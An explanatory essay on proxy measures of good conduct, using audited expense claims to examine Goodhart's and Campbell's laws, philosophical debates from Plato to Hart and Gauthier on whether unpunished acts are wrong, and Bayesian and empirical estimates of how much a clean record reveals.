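# Proxy Measures of Good Conduct and How They Diverge from the Conduct They Track

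## What is a proxy for good conduct, and why do we use one?

A proxy measure of good conduct is something easy to observe that people or institutions use in place of the conduct they care about. Employers judge staff by their disciplinary files, patients judge surgeons by complaints and survival rates, and parents judge schools by examination results. They use these proxies because they rarely see the conduct itself, or see only a small part of it.

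Take a firm that pays back its employees' travel and meals. Employees file expense claims, and auditors pick one claim in twenty at random and check it. If the auditors have found no false claim from an employee, the firm calls that employee honest. Honest claiming is the target conduct here, meaning the way of acting that a judge or an institution cares about. The firm does not observe it. It observes a clean record: the absence, over a stated period, of any misconduct that somebody detected or punished. (The period matters. "Nothing found since January" and "nothing found in fifteen years" are both clean records.)

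How much the firm can learn from a clean record depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that misconduct, if it happens, is discovered within a stated period. For a single false claim, this is lower than the audit rate because an auditor may accept a forged receipt as real. If auditors check one claim in twenty and recognise a false one four times in five, a false claim has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent chance of discovery. Someone who cheats every week is more likely to be caught over a year.

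Suppose the firm starts paying a bonus for a clean record, or promoting only people who have one. It has then put the proxy under optimisation pressure, which is how strongly choice, reward, selection or training pushes towards a high value of the proxy. This pressure matters even if nobody changes their behaviour. If a firm dismisses everyone it catches cheating, after some years it will employ honest people and the cheats its auditors missed.

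### Records, outcomes and evaluations

One of the three kinds of proxy for good conduct is a record, meaning the absence of detection, complaint or sanction (a penalty imposed by the law, an employer or public opinion). Misconduct can be detected without leading to a complaint or sanction. For example, a manager may discover that the best salesman pads his claims and decide to say nothing. A record also depends on how hard somebody looked for misconduct. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, a paper on how to evaluate government programmes, pointed out that for many crimes a change in the official rate reflects a change in what the police are doing more than a change in the number of crimes.

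The absence of harm is an outcome proxy for good conduct, but too many other things also affect outcomes. For example, a firm might end the year within its travel budget and conclude that its staff claimed expenses honestly, when falling fares may have saved more than dishonest staff overclaimed. In a year of rising fares, an entirely honest staff can overspend.

Evaluations are scores, tests and approval, such as an employee's 95 per cent on the firm's ethics quiz or a manager's rating of her integrity as excellent. Evaluators react to what they happen to see. The quiz mainly shows the firm that she knows the rules, which a careful cheat also needs to know.

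We can also sort proxies by how they relate to the target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on decision theory, Neth represents true value as a function of *n* features of the world and studies proxies that depend on only *k* < *n* of them. An audit that compares amounts with receipts is a proxy of this kind, because it checks whether the sums are right but not whether the trip was necessary. Neth mentions two other kinds. A proxy can include all the right features but weigh them too simply, as when the firm counts false claims and gives a coffee the same weight as a transatlantic flight. Or it can share no features with the target and merely correlate with it, as is roughly true of the ethics quiz. The distinction matters in practice because the firm can correct bad weights with data it already holds, but reweighting cannot add a feature that nobody recorded.

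### What the judge wants to know

People also use the same proxy to answer different questions. One is whether an act was permissible, meaning not morally wrong, regardless of the agent's motive or whether anyone finds out. Another is whether the act had moral worth, which is the credit an agent deserves for a right action and depends on why she did it. Often the person judging really wants to know about the agent's disposition, her standing tendency to act in a certain way across circumstances, including ones that never arise.

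The expense claims show how easily a person's acts, motives, character and record can diverge. An employee who files a truthful claim only because she thinks the auditors have singled her out has done something permissible, but most people would give her little credit for it. If a man who has been scrupulous for twenty years pads one claim in a desperate month, the act is wrong, but it would be rash to call him a dishonest person. An employee who never travels has a spotless record because he has filed no claims, so the firm knows nothing about how he would use a company card on a trip.

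A firm deciding whether to pay an expense claim needs to know whether that claim is honest, while a firm choosing a finance director needs to know whether the candidate is disposed to act honestly. A clean record of past claims can be decent evidence for the first decision but poor evidence for the second. Even a complete and accurate record is only a sample of the candidate's conduct, taken from situations in which they never controlled the accounts.

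### Why nobody does without proxies

Some conduct is hidden. For example, a restaurant receipt shows the total but not who was at the table, so only the diners know whether it was a business dinner. When conduct is bad, the person who knows most about it usually has the best reason to keep quiet.

Conduct that is open to inspection can still cost a great deal to inspect. Neth gives the trade-off a simple form: paying to find and pursue the true value is worth it only if the cost is no greater than the value lost by pursuing the proxy instead. If checking every claim would cost the firm £300,000 a year, and sampling lets through £80,000 of false ones that a full check would stop, the firm should sample. (This counts only money. A firm that minds dishonesty for its own sake would have to put a figure on that too, and it is not obvious how.)

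Defining good conduct is the harder problem. It is unclear whether it is honest to claim for a better seat on a night flight before a morning meeting, or what counts as a "reasonable" dinner. Even with unlimited auditors, the firm would still need a rule, and that rule would simplify what the firm cares about. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) build this limitation into their model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their regulator has a true goal *G*, which assigns a value to every state of the world, but knows too little to act on *G* and so acts on a metric *M*.

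When the target has no agreed definition, someone can always claim that the proxy was the target all along. Campbell describes an experiment in Texarkana in which a school system paid outside contractors based on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific items on the final test, then argued in their defense that a higher score was the agreed goal. Most people found this scandalous, which makes sense only if they thought the goal was for the children to learn, even though nobody had written that into the payment rule.

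Giving up formal measures does not get rid of proxies. If a firm scrapped its audits and relied on managers' sense of who is trustworthy, its proxy would be the managers' approval, which outsiders would find harder to check. Campbell, though very pessimistic about indicators, recommended strict numerical scores for deciding who gets a place on an oversubscribed social programme. He thought the gain in fairness outweighed the drawbacks, and he noticed that administrators resisted because they liked being free to make exceptions, even to rules they had designed.

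### Validity, and why it may not last

A proxy is valid to the extent that better values of it go with better conduct. To find out whether its clean records are valid, the firm has to measure the conduct itself properly at least once. For example, it could have auditors check every claim from 200 employees for one year, without telling anyone, and compare the results with the ordinary one-in-twenty sample. If the people with clean samples filed fewer false claims than the rest, the record has some validity.

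The firm, though, found the correlation between honesty and clean records among people who had no special reason to want a clean record. Their clean records came from honesty and some luck. Once the firm announces its bonus, the desire to earn it will also produce clean records. Some employees will stop cheating, while others will forge their records more carefully. Both groups will end up with better records, and the firm cannot tell from the records which group is larger. To find out, it would have to repeat the expensive full audit.

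Hood and Piotrowska make the same argument about government accounts in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*. If officials have no incentive to misreport spending, the reported and true figures are likely to match. Once there is a reward for showing a high or low number, the reported figure also reflects the effect of that reward and can no longer be compared with earlier figures. If the reward was there from the beginning, there is no undistorted figure to compare with. Alison Wolf made the same basic point about school examinations, saying that people, "unlike beams, do not simply lie there" while somebody measures them, especially when the result affects their future.

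A proxy can still be partly valid. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if, near the starting point, raising it also raises true value. A small bonus, for example, might make people at the firm more honest before forgery becomes worth the effort. The point where this stops, and the mechanisms by which pushing harder can turn a good proxy into a harmful one, depend on the case.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

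Most people who raise this worry cite Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a former chief adviser to the Bank of England. The original remark was about money. In the early 1970s central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply as an intermediate step. There are several ways of totalling the money in an economy, and each country naturally chose the total that had, up to then, moved most steadily with national income in current prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his own account of the episode, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 would have loosened them anyway. What struck him was that the breakdown seemed worst for the very totals that the banks had chosen as targets. (Part of that needs no change in anybody's behaviour,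 since a search for the best past fit also tends to pick out a lucky one.)

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he offered "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He says he meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, based on only limited observation. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge scientist who collected versions of the law, passes on one explanation of the monetary case, that financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset. Goodhart adds that the authorities also want to report success and may go easy on manipulation when they notice it, a point that people who quote him tend to leave out. In the expense example, a compliance director who has just told the board that 98 per cent of staff have clean records has little reason to ask for more audits.

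Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the study of social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably has precedence. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* appeared in a Dartmouth College series in 1976, though writers often date it to the 1979 journal version, and he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974. The more "any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He proposed these as two laws, "at least for the U.S. scene", but thought the problem might be universal and pointed to an extensive Soviet literature on the harm production targets did in factories. He called his evidence predominantly anecdotal.

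One of his anecdotes compares voting with the census in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. He also gave an example that seemed to conflict with a strict reading of his laws. The American cost-of-living index was already used to make decisions, but it still seemed relatively immune to distortion.

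The version of Goodhart's law that most people know came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated the law as the claim "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) followed him in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, with "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers regularly credit Strathern's wording to Goodhart; Neth, for instance, cites Goodhart's 1975 paper for it. Both later versions omit Goodhart's "tend to", which left room for exceptions like the cost-of-living index.

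The three statements also differ in what they claim. Strathern's describes a loss of information. In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less the degree helps anybody tell them apart, which could happen even if they were learning more than before. Campbell's second law is about damage to the activity itself, as when teaching to the test crowds out other teaching. If the firm's bonus persuaded every employee to claim honestly, Campbell's second law would not apply, but Strathern's sentence still would, because a clean record would no longer distinguish one employee from another.

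## Is an act wrong only if it is punished?

The distinction between target conduct and proxy assumes that an expense claim can be dishonest even if nobody ever finds out. Someone could deny this by holding that an act is wrong only if it is punished, and only because it is. On this view, an employee with a clean record has done nothing wrong, the record is not a proxy for anything, and when a padded claim gets past the auditors, there is no gap between record and conduct to explain.

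Few people would say that murder is wrong only if it is punished, but serious writers have defended views close to that. Some concern what makes an act wrong or a breach of duty. Others concern whether anyone has a reason to avoid wrong acts when there is no risk of a penalty. People often argue that there is no such reason and then talk as if they had shown that the acts were not wrong.

### The ring of Gyges

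In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon is dissatisfied with Socrates' defence of justice, so he puts the opposite case as well as he can, though he does not believe it himself. He starts with where justice comes from. On this account, the best thing for anyone is to do injustice and get away with it, and the worst is to suffer injustice with no power to retaliate. People who cannot get the best and fear the worst agree on laws that forbid injustice altogether. They put up with justice as a compromise because they are too weak to do better.

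Glaucon argues that people are just only because they have to be. He tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it inwards makes him invisible. Gyges gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would behave in the same way if each had such a ring.

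Glaucon's claim is partly a prediction about what people do when nobody can catch them, which experimenters have since studied. If it is true of everyone, then people are just out of fear, but it doesn't follow that Gyges did nothing unjust, and Glaucon never suggests that. He concludes that wherever a man thinks he can "safely be unjust, there he is unjust", which makes sense only if an act can be unjust when nobody detects it.

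Glaucon then asks whether the just or the unjust life is better, and he thinks we can tell only if we separate conduct from reputation completely. He imagines a perfectly unjust man with the greatest possible reputation for justice, who can repair any slip and has the money and friends to deal with complaints. He compares this man with a perfectly just one whom everyone believes to be the worst of men until he dies. People whip the just man, rack him, burn out his eyes and finally impale him. Glaucon takes away the just man's good name because, if others honoured and rewarded him for being just, we could not tell whether he cared about justice or about the rewards.

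Glaucon's comparison resembles an experiment that separates two things that normally go together. The unjust man has the best possible reputation, which is the proxy, and the worst possible conduct, which is the target. The just man has the reverse. Glaucon thinks any master of injustice would deliberately seek a good reputation, since a wrongdoer whom others find out "is nobody".

His brother Adeimantus blames parents and teachers. They tell children to be just for the sake of a good reputation, which brings public office and a good marriage. A clever young man will conclude that the reputation is all he needs. He can join a secret society to hide what he does and learn rhetoric to persuade the courts. If the gods see everything, he can use his profits to pay for sacrifices to them. Adeimantus therefore asks Socrates to leave reputation out and say what justice does to the person who has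 it, even if no god or human can see it.

So Socrates has to show that the just man is better off than the unjust one even after they have swapped reputations. He argues that the soul has three parts: reason, appetite, and a "spirited" part that gets angry and cares about honour. In a just person each part does its own job and reason is in charge, and this order is to the soul what health is to the body. Socrates concludes that a man who uses the ring makes himself a slave to his appetites, whatever he gains by it, and is less happy than a man who leaves it alone and keeps control of himself.

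Socrates' argument has a well-known gap. The philosopher David Sachs argued in 1963 that Socrates also needs to show that people with well-ordered souls do not steal, cheat or kill for gain, but never properly does so. An embezzler who drinks little and plans years ahead seems to have plenty of self-control. But even if Socrates is wrong about happiness and the unjust man on his throne is happier, that man is still unjust.

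### Duty as the chance of a penalty

Legal philosophers have tied duty to punishment more directly. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), Austin defined a command as a wish expressed by someone with the power and intention to harm anyone who ignores it. To have a duty is to be liable to that harm, which he called the sanction. He thought that "command", "duty" and "sanction" all stand for the same complex idea and differ only in which part of it they emphasize.

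Austin wrote that a duty exists wherever there is "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil", even if the evil never follows. If a false expense claim has a 4 per cent chance of discovery, and discovery brings a penalty, every employee has a duty to claim honestly. The 96 false claims in a hundred that go undiscovered breach that duty just as much as the four that are caught. So Austin's account does not support the view that someone who goes unpunished has done nothing wrong, though he seems the most likely person to defend it.

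Austin's account implies that a duty disappears when the chance of harm reaches zero, so a man with Gyges' ring would have no legal duties. Austin held that an obligation is stronger when the threatened harm is greater or more likely. By "stronger" he meant only that people are more likely to obey, so the firm could strengthen its staff's obligation to be honest by hiring more auditors, even though a false claim takes the same money from the firm whoever checks it. But he counted God's laws, as well as human ones, as laws in the full sense, which on his definition means that they carry their own sanctions, and a ring would not hide anyone from God.

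The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes began *The Path of the Law* (1897) with the fact that people pay lawyers to tell them when they risk trouble with the courts. A legal duty, he said, is "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a man suffer if he does or omits certain things. The duty to keep a contract, for example, is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it. Holmes said that someone who wants to know only the law should look at it like a "bad man" who has no interest in his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail.

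### Being obliged and having an obligation

The best-known reply comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money. We would say that the victim was obliged to hand it over, but not that he had an obligation to.

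According to Hart, "He was obliged to pay" is mainly a statement about psychology. It means that the victim expected something bad to happen if he refused, and paid to avoid it. Whether "He had an obligation" is true does not depend on what anyone expected or feared. A man may have an obligation to report for military service even if he is sure that nobody will ever find him, and even if he never reports.

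Austin could answer that he meant the real chance of harm, whatever the man believes about it. Hart replies that if "he has an obligation to report" meant "he is likely to suffer if he does not", it would be contradictory to say that a man has an obligation to report but will certainly get away with not reporting because he has bribed the police and the court. People often say things like this without confusing anyone. Austin's "smallest chance" does not help, because in this example there is no chance.

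One could still dismiss this as a point about how people talk, but Hart thought a different objection was more fundamental. Where there is a rule, breaking it is a reason for the penalty and justifies it, as well as being a sign that a penalty is coming. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to discipline an employee for a false claim. If the duty to claim honestly were only a prediction of what managers do to people who lie, she would have to decide by predicting her own decision. She needs a reason to decide one way or the other, and the employee's breach of the rule gives her one.

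Hart compares someone who sees duties only as forecasts to an observer who has watched a traffic light long enough to learn that when it turns red, cars will probably stop. The observer treats the red light as a sign that cars will stop, just as clouds are a sign of rain. His forecasts may be very good and may keep him out of trouble. But he misses that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop, and use the rule to criticise people who drive through a red light. Hart calls the drivers' attitude the internal point of view.

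Shapiro points out in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that the bad man is an insider too, since he lives under the law like everyone else, but he does not accept its rules as standards. Shapiro describes how people would think if they took legal duties to be only threats. Anyone who saw a way to escape punishment would consider himself free to disobey, and would not criticise others for doing the same. They would not understand why anyone resents a colleague who falsifies his expenses and never gets caught.

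Hart shows that "he had a duty" does not mean "he would have suffered for breaking it", but he does not show which of our supposed duties are morally real. In his sense, people can accept a rule without believing that it is morally right. Shapiro mentions judges who might apply the law only for the pay, and he agrees that a rule does not become binding just because a group treats it as binding.

Hart also concedes that if officials hardly ever punished anyone, there might be little point in telling people about their legal obligations. But this condition applies to the legal system as a whole, and an individual can have an obligation within a working system while facing no risk of punishment himself. Himma, a legal philosopher who builds on Hart's work, gives coercion a larger role. He argues that a citizen's legal obligation consists in the law authorising the state to use force against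 people who do not comply. Even then, the state may never use the force it is authorised to use, as when a court issues a warrant for a man whom the police never find.

### A fine and a tax

Holmes himself supplied a good test case when he asked what difference it makes to the bad man whether he is fined or taxed the same amount for the same act. If duties are only predictions of cost, it should make none.

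Suppose one firm charges a £50 handling fee for each late expense claim, and another fines employees £50 for each false claim. An employee who pays the fee has used a service at its price, while one who pays the fine has done something the firm told her not to do. The difference also shows when someone escapes paying. A late filer who dodges the fee owes the firm £50, and the matter is closed once she pays it. Someone who made a false claim still lied, even if she pays the fine years later.

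Holmes knew that courts argue about whether a charge is a penalty or a tax. He took this to support his view that the label matters only if the law attaches further consequences to it. Outside criminal law, he could think of only two, both minor in his view. A contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful, and a wrongdoer who has to pay all the damages cannot recover a share from his fellow wrongdoers. Without these rules, he thought, the bad man would see no difference between a penalty and a tax.

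That is true of the bad man, but other people need to know the law too. Shapiro quotes Hart on the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if somebody will tell him what that is. He would understand from a tax on whisky that he may drink it if he pays, and from a fine for drink-driving that he must not do it. Even if the whisky tax were raised, he would not conclude that he must not drink whisky. In *The Variety of Laws*, another chapter of his book, Hart notes that we call disobeying the criminal law an "offence" or a "breach of duty"; we don't use these words for buying taxed whisky.

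If a council sets its parking fines at about the price of a car park and never objects to people who pay them every day, it is hard to say whether the council is forbidding the parking or selling it. Holmes was right that the name of a charge does not settle this. We would have to find out whether the council wants people to stop.

Holmes told his audience that he was separating law from morals only in order to learn the law, and asked them to imagine themselves "indifferent to other and greater things" for a moment. It would be unfair to read him as saying that you can do what you like if you can get away with it. *Holmes on Law and Morality*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, treats the bad man as a heuristic for distinguishing law from morality and social convention. The heuristic works only if there is an ethical rule for the bad man to ignore. Holmes also said that nobody would deny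 that courts enforce wrong statutes, which would make no sense if enforcement were the test of right and wrong.

### What ought to be punished

John Stuart Mill seems to support the sanction view better, because he was writing about morality and made punishment part of the meaning of "wrong". In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he argues that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person "ought to be punished in some way or other for doing it", whether by the law, other people's opinion or the person's own conscience. He wanted to separate duties, which others may make us perform as they may make us repay a debt, from things that are merely good to do. We might admire a man who gives his weekends to a charity, but we do not think anyone should make him do it.

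Someone might try to get from Mill's definition to the proxy as follows:

1. If an act is wrong, the person who did it ought to be punished.
2. Nobody punished this person.
3. So the act was not wrong.

The argument is invalid because its first premise is about what should happen and its second is about what did happen. The conclusion follows only if we add that everyone who ought to be punished is punished.

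Mill gives reasons to reject that extra premise. He says that prudence, or the interests of other people, may count against forcing someone to do their duty. He thought we would like to see justice enforced down to the smallest details of life but are rightly afraid of giving a magistrate so much power. When we keep the law out for such reasons, we regard the wrongdoer's impunity as an evil and try to make up for it by expressing disapproval. If going unpunished made an act acceptable, no unpunished act would be unjust, and we would have nothing to make up for.

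Courts also punish people they shouldn't. They convict innocent people by mistake, and they convict people for breaking unjust laws. Mill thought everyone admitted that laws could be unjust. So a conviction on someone's record can also mislead us about whether they acted wrongly.

Even if guilt counts as punishment, some wrong acts go unpunished, because not all wrongdoers feel guilty. Hart mentions a hardened swindler who makes off without paying his rent and feels no pressure to pay it. Mill's definition still counts his act as wrong, because it requires only that his conscience ought to reproach him. Guilt can also be undeserved, as when an employee lies awake over an honest rounding error of 50 pence. Disciplinary files don't record guilt in either case.

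We can also ask why someone ought to be punished. Suppose two employees file identical false claims, and auditors randomly select only one claim to check. We would explain why the employee who was caught deserves a penalty by citing the lie, the money and perhaps the colleagues who claimed honestly. These reasons apply equally to the other employee. The random selection explains why only one of them was penalized, but not why either deserved to be.

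Mill's definition may be wrong for another reason. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a harmful drug because the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle. Some philosophers would say she acted wrongly but has a complete excuse, so nobody should punish her and she should not reproach herself. Others would say she did nothing wrong, given what she could have known. If the first group is right, an act can be wrong without deserving punishment, and the link between wrongness and punishment is weaker than Mill thought. That would make it even harder to infer good conduct from a lack of punishment.

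### Why be honest if nobody can tell?

Someone who accepts all this can still ask why a person should care about doing wrong if nobody will ever know. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole raise this question. The Foole grants that people make agreements and sometimes break them, and that we may call this injustice, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable if it serves a person's own good.

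The Foole therefore concedes that an act can be wrong even if it goes unpunished. His question still matters to anyone who relies on clean records. If the Foole is right, a rational employee will be honest when the auditors might catch him and dishonest when they cannot, and his record will show only the honest conduct.

Hobbes has two replies. First, breaking an agreement is a bad bet even if it turns out well, since a good result that nobody could have foreseen does not make a choice reasonable. Second, nobody can survive alone. People need allies for their defence, and allies will accept a cheat only by mistake, which he cannot count on. Both replies depend on the size of the risk, so they work well against someone who betrays his allies in a war but less well against someone who can add £8 to a taxi fare with almost no chance of discovery.

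David Hume considered this second kind of person in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and nearly always follows it, but breaks it when he can do so safely and for a good profit. Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that would satisfy him. He pointed out that knaves tend to get greedy and give themselves away, and that they lose their peace of mind and the satisfaction of looking back on their lives with approval. But someone who does not care about his integrity will not miss it, and a knave who is sensible enough may not get greedy.

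David Gauthier tried to do better in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), appealing only to self-interest. He argued that we should compare dispositions rather than single acts. A "straightforward maximiser" cheats whenever she would gain by it, while a "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements with people she expects to keep theirs, even when cheating would benefit her. If other people can partly see which disposition someone has, they will offer the constrained maximiser deals that they would not offer the straightforward one.

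Whether this makes honesty worthwhile depends on how well people can tell. Suppose that an honest deal is worth 2/3 to each side, having no deal is worth 1/3, cheating an honest partner is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Let *r* be the share of honest people in the population, *p* the chance that two honest people recognise each other and make a deal, and *q* the chance that a cheat passes for honest when he meets an honest person. Compared with having no deal:

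- The honest person gains 1/3 with probability *rp* and loses 1/3 with probability (1 − *r*)*q*.
- The cheat gains 2/3 with probability *rq*.

Honesty therefore does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population is honest, honest people must recognise each other more than three times as often as a cheat fools them. If only a tenth is honest, the ratio must be more than eleven, and even if nearly everyone is honest, it must be more than two.

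This improves on Hobbes because it gives a person a reason to be honest even when nobody could detect a particular dishonest act. That reason is still self-interest, as it is for Kant's shopkeeper. But the argument depends on *q* being small, and cheats have good reason to get better at passing for honest. Glaucon's perfectly unjust man, with his perfect reputation, always passes. Honest people can also get better at spotting cheats, but nothing in the argument guarantees that they will keep up.

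A person could also have a narrower disposition than the two Gauthier compares, and keep every agreement except when the gain is large and discovery is practically impossible. Such chances may come up once in ten years, so her friends and colleagues see almost exactly what they would see if she were honest. She is Hume's knave again, and it is hard to see how people would learn to exclude her.

Even if it is rational to become honest, it may not be rational to act honestly on each occasion. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally. A man who threatens to blow up his own house if burglars come in may be safer if he really would do it, but it would still be stupid to do it once they are inside. Gauthier thought instead that if a disposition is rational, so are the acts that express it. This may not convince someone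 who has already gained all the benefits of seeming trustworthy and now has one safe chance to steal.

The argument also covers only people who have something to offer. A constrained maximiser keeps her agreements because she wants others to make agreements with her. She gains no such benefit from being fair to someone too weak to help her or exclude her from agreements. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. A carer who steals from a patient with severe dementia may lose no future agreements with the patient, and if the patient has no visitors, nobody else may ever notice.

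Hobbes's argument depends on other people noticing what someone does, and Gauthier's depends on their noticing what someone is like. Neither argument applies to a man who wears Gyges's ring of invisibility and whose face doesn't reveal his character. If he has a reason not to steal, it has to come from the harm he would do to others or, as Socrates thought, from what stealing would do to him.

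## How much does a clean record tell us?

Auditors in an ordinary firm catch some of the employees who cheat, so an employee they have not caught is a little more likely to be honest than employees in general. We can calculate how much more likely with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### Ten clean years

Suppose that 20 per cent of a firm's employees pad their expense claims, that auditors have a 10 per cent chance of catching any given padder in a year, and that they never accuse an honest employee. (If each false claim has a 4 per cent chance of discovery, as in the earlier example, this is roughly the yearly risk for someone who pads two or three claims.)

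In a firm of 1,000 people, 200 pad their claims and 800 do not. After a year the auditors have caught 20 padders. That leaves 980 people with clean records, of whom 180 (18.4 per cent) are padders. Padders made up 20 per cent of the whole firm, so the firm has learned very little about any employee from one clean year.

For longer records, let *p* be the share of padders at the start and *d* the yearly chance of catching one. A padder stays clean for *n* years with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*, and an honest employee always stays clean. So the probability that someone with *n* clean years is a padder is

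*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* / [*p*(1 − *d*)^*n* + (1 − *p*)].

With *p* = 0.2, *d* = 0.1 and *n* = 10, this comes to 8.0 per cent. That is a real improvement, but about one in twelve people with a clean ten-year record is still cheating.

Now suppose the padders learn which claims the auditors check, perhaps by noticing that nobody looks at taxi fares under £30. If their yearly risk of being caught falls to 1 per cent, ten clean years leave the probability at 18.4 per cent, the same as one clean year did at the old risk. The firm would also catch about 2 people a year instead of 20, and a manager who saw only the disciplinary files might think the staff had become more honest.

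| Yearly chance of catching a padder | Probability of padding after 1 clean year | After 10 clean years | Clean years needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 18.4% | 320 |
| 10% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 31 |
| 50% | 11.1% | 0.02% | 5 |

If misconduct has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered each year, ten clean years are close to proof of good conduct. A clean record is weak evidence when discovery is unlikely, and its length matters much less than people tend to assume. The same formula applies to an accident-free record, with the chance of an accident replacing the chance of discovery.

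The calculation assumes that all padders are equally likely to be caught, so it overstates how strongly a clean record indicates honesty. Suppose that half of them are careless and have a 19 per cent chance of being caught each year, while the other half are careful and have a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, but the probability of padding after ten clean years is 11.4 per cent instead of 8.0, because the auditors have caught most of the careless padders and few of the careful ones. Nearly nine in ten of the padders who still have clean records are careful.

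How much a clean record tells the firm also depends on what kind of cheating it is worried about. Someone who pads a claim every week, with a 4 per cent chance of being caught each time, has an 88 per cent chance of being caught within a year. Two clean years are therefore strong evidence that an employee is not padding claims weekly, but almost no evidence about whether he pads one hotel bill every summer.

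If auditors sometimes accuse honest people, a clean record is even weaker evidence of honesty, because some honest employees will not have one. Nobody can learn anything from the records if auditors are as likely to accuse an honest employee as a padder. If auditors never make false accusations, a single discovery proves that an employee has padded, however many clean years they have.

This does not determine how the firm should treat the employee. The firm may have good reasons to presume him innocent whether the figure is 8 or 18 per cent.

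### Counting the frauds that nobody caught

To use the formula, a firm has to know how many of its employees cheat and how often auditors catch them. Usually it knows neither. It can count only the cheats it has caught, and the connection between the three quantities is

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud).

If auditors catch 20 padders in a firm of 1,000, and they catch one padder in ten, the firm has about 200 padders. The catch rate is hard to measure directly because we would have to count frauds that nobody has discovered.

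In 2023 three financial economists published a way around this problem for large American companies. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that in 2001 audited about a fifth of the large companies on the US stock market, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounting scandal broke that autumn, suspicion fell on Andersen's other clients. They had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another scandal like Enron's. Journalists and short sellers, investors who make money when a share price falls, also went looking for the next big scandal.

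The economists counted only frauds that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred companies from starting these frauds. The comparison was between 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 companies with other auditors, and it needed two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were no more and no less likely to commit fraud than other companies.
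2. After the collapse, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients.

Under these assumptions, the share of former Andersen clients exposed is the share that committed fraud. The share of other companies exposed is that same number multiplied by the normal chance of detection. Dividing the second share by the first cancels the unknown amount of fraud and leaves the normal chance of detection. For instance, if 3 per cent of former Andersen clients and 1 per cent of other companies were exposed, the normal chance of detection would be one third.

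The answer depended on what they counted as misconduct:

- For frauds that auditors exposed, the chance of detection was 0.29. There were only 21 of these.
- For restatements, where a company corrects its published accounts, it was 0.34, leaving out clerical errors.
- For shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud, meaning that a company misled investors about something important, it was 0.47.
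- For enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, it was 0.52.

The economists prefer the figure that pools the first two, because a new auditor is well placed to find false accounts but is unlikely to discover, for example, that an auction house has been fixing prices with its rival. The pooled detection rate is 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two frauds in three go undetected.

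They call 0.33 an upper bound because the second assumption, that every fraud among Andersen's former clients was found, is almost certainly too generous. If only 80 per cent were found, the normal chance of detection would be 0.33 times 0.8, or about 0.26. The Enron scandal also made people more suspicious of companies that had nothing to do with Andersen. This exposed more frauds in the comparison group and raised the ratio, so the chance of detection in normal times was probably lower still.

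But 0.33 is an upper bound only if the first assumption holds. If Andersen's clients had been one and a half times as fraudulent as other companies, the same data would imply a detection rate of about 0.5. This is an obvious worry because people now associate Andersen with Enron. The economists compared the two groups on eight measures over 1998–2000 and never found significantly more fraud among Andersen's clients. In 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups had about the same rates of exposed misconduct.

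These checks are good but not conclusive, because four of the eight measures count only misconduct that somebody detected. If Andersen had been a lax auditor, its clients could have committed more fraud before 2001 and still had equally clean records, which is the problem the study was meant to solve. The comparison for 2004–2006 cannot rule this out, because by then the companies had other auditors. The remaining four measures are more helpful because they don't depend on detection. They come from two scores that use patterns in a company's published figures to estimate how likely it is to be manipulating its accounts. On these scores, Andersen's clients looked the same as other companies or slightly better.

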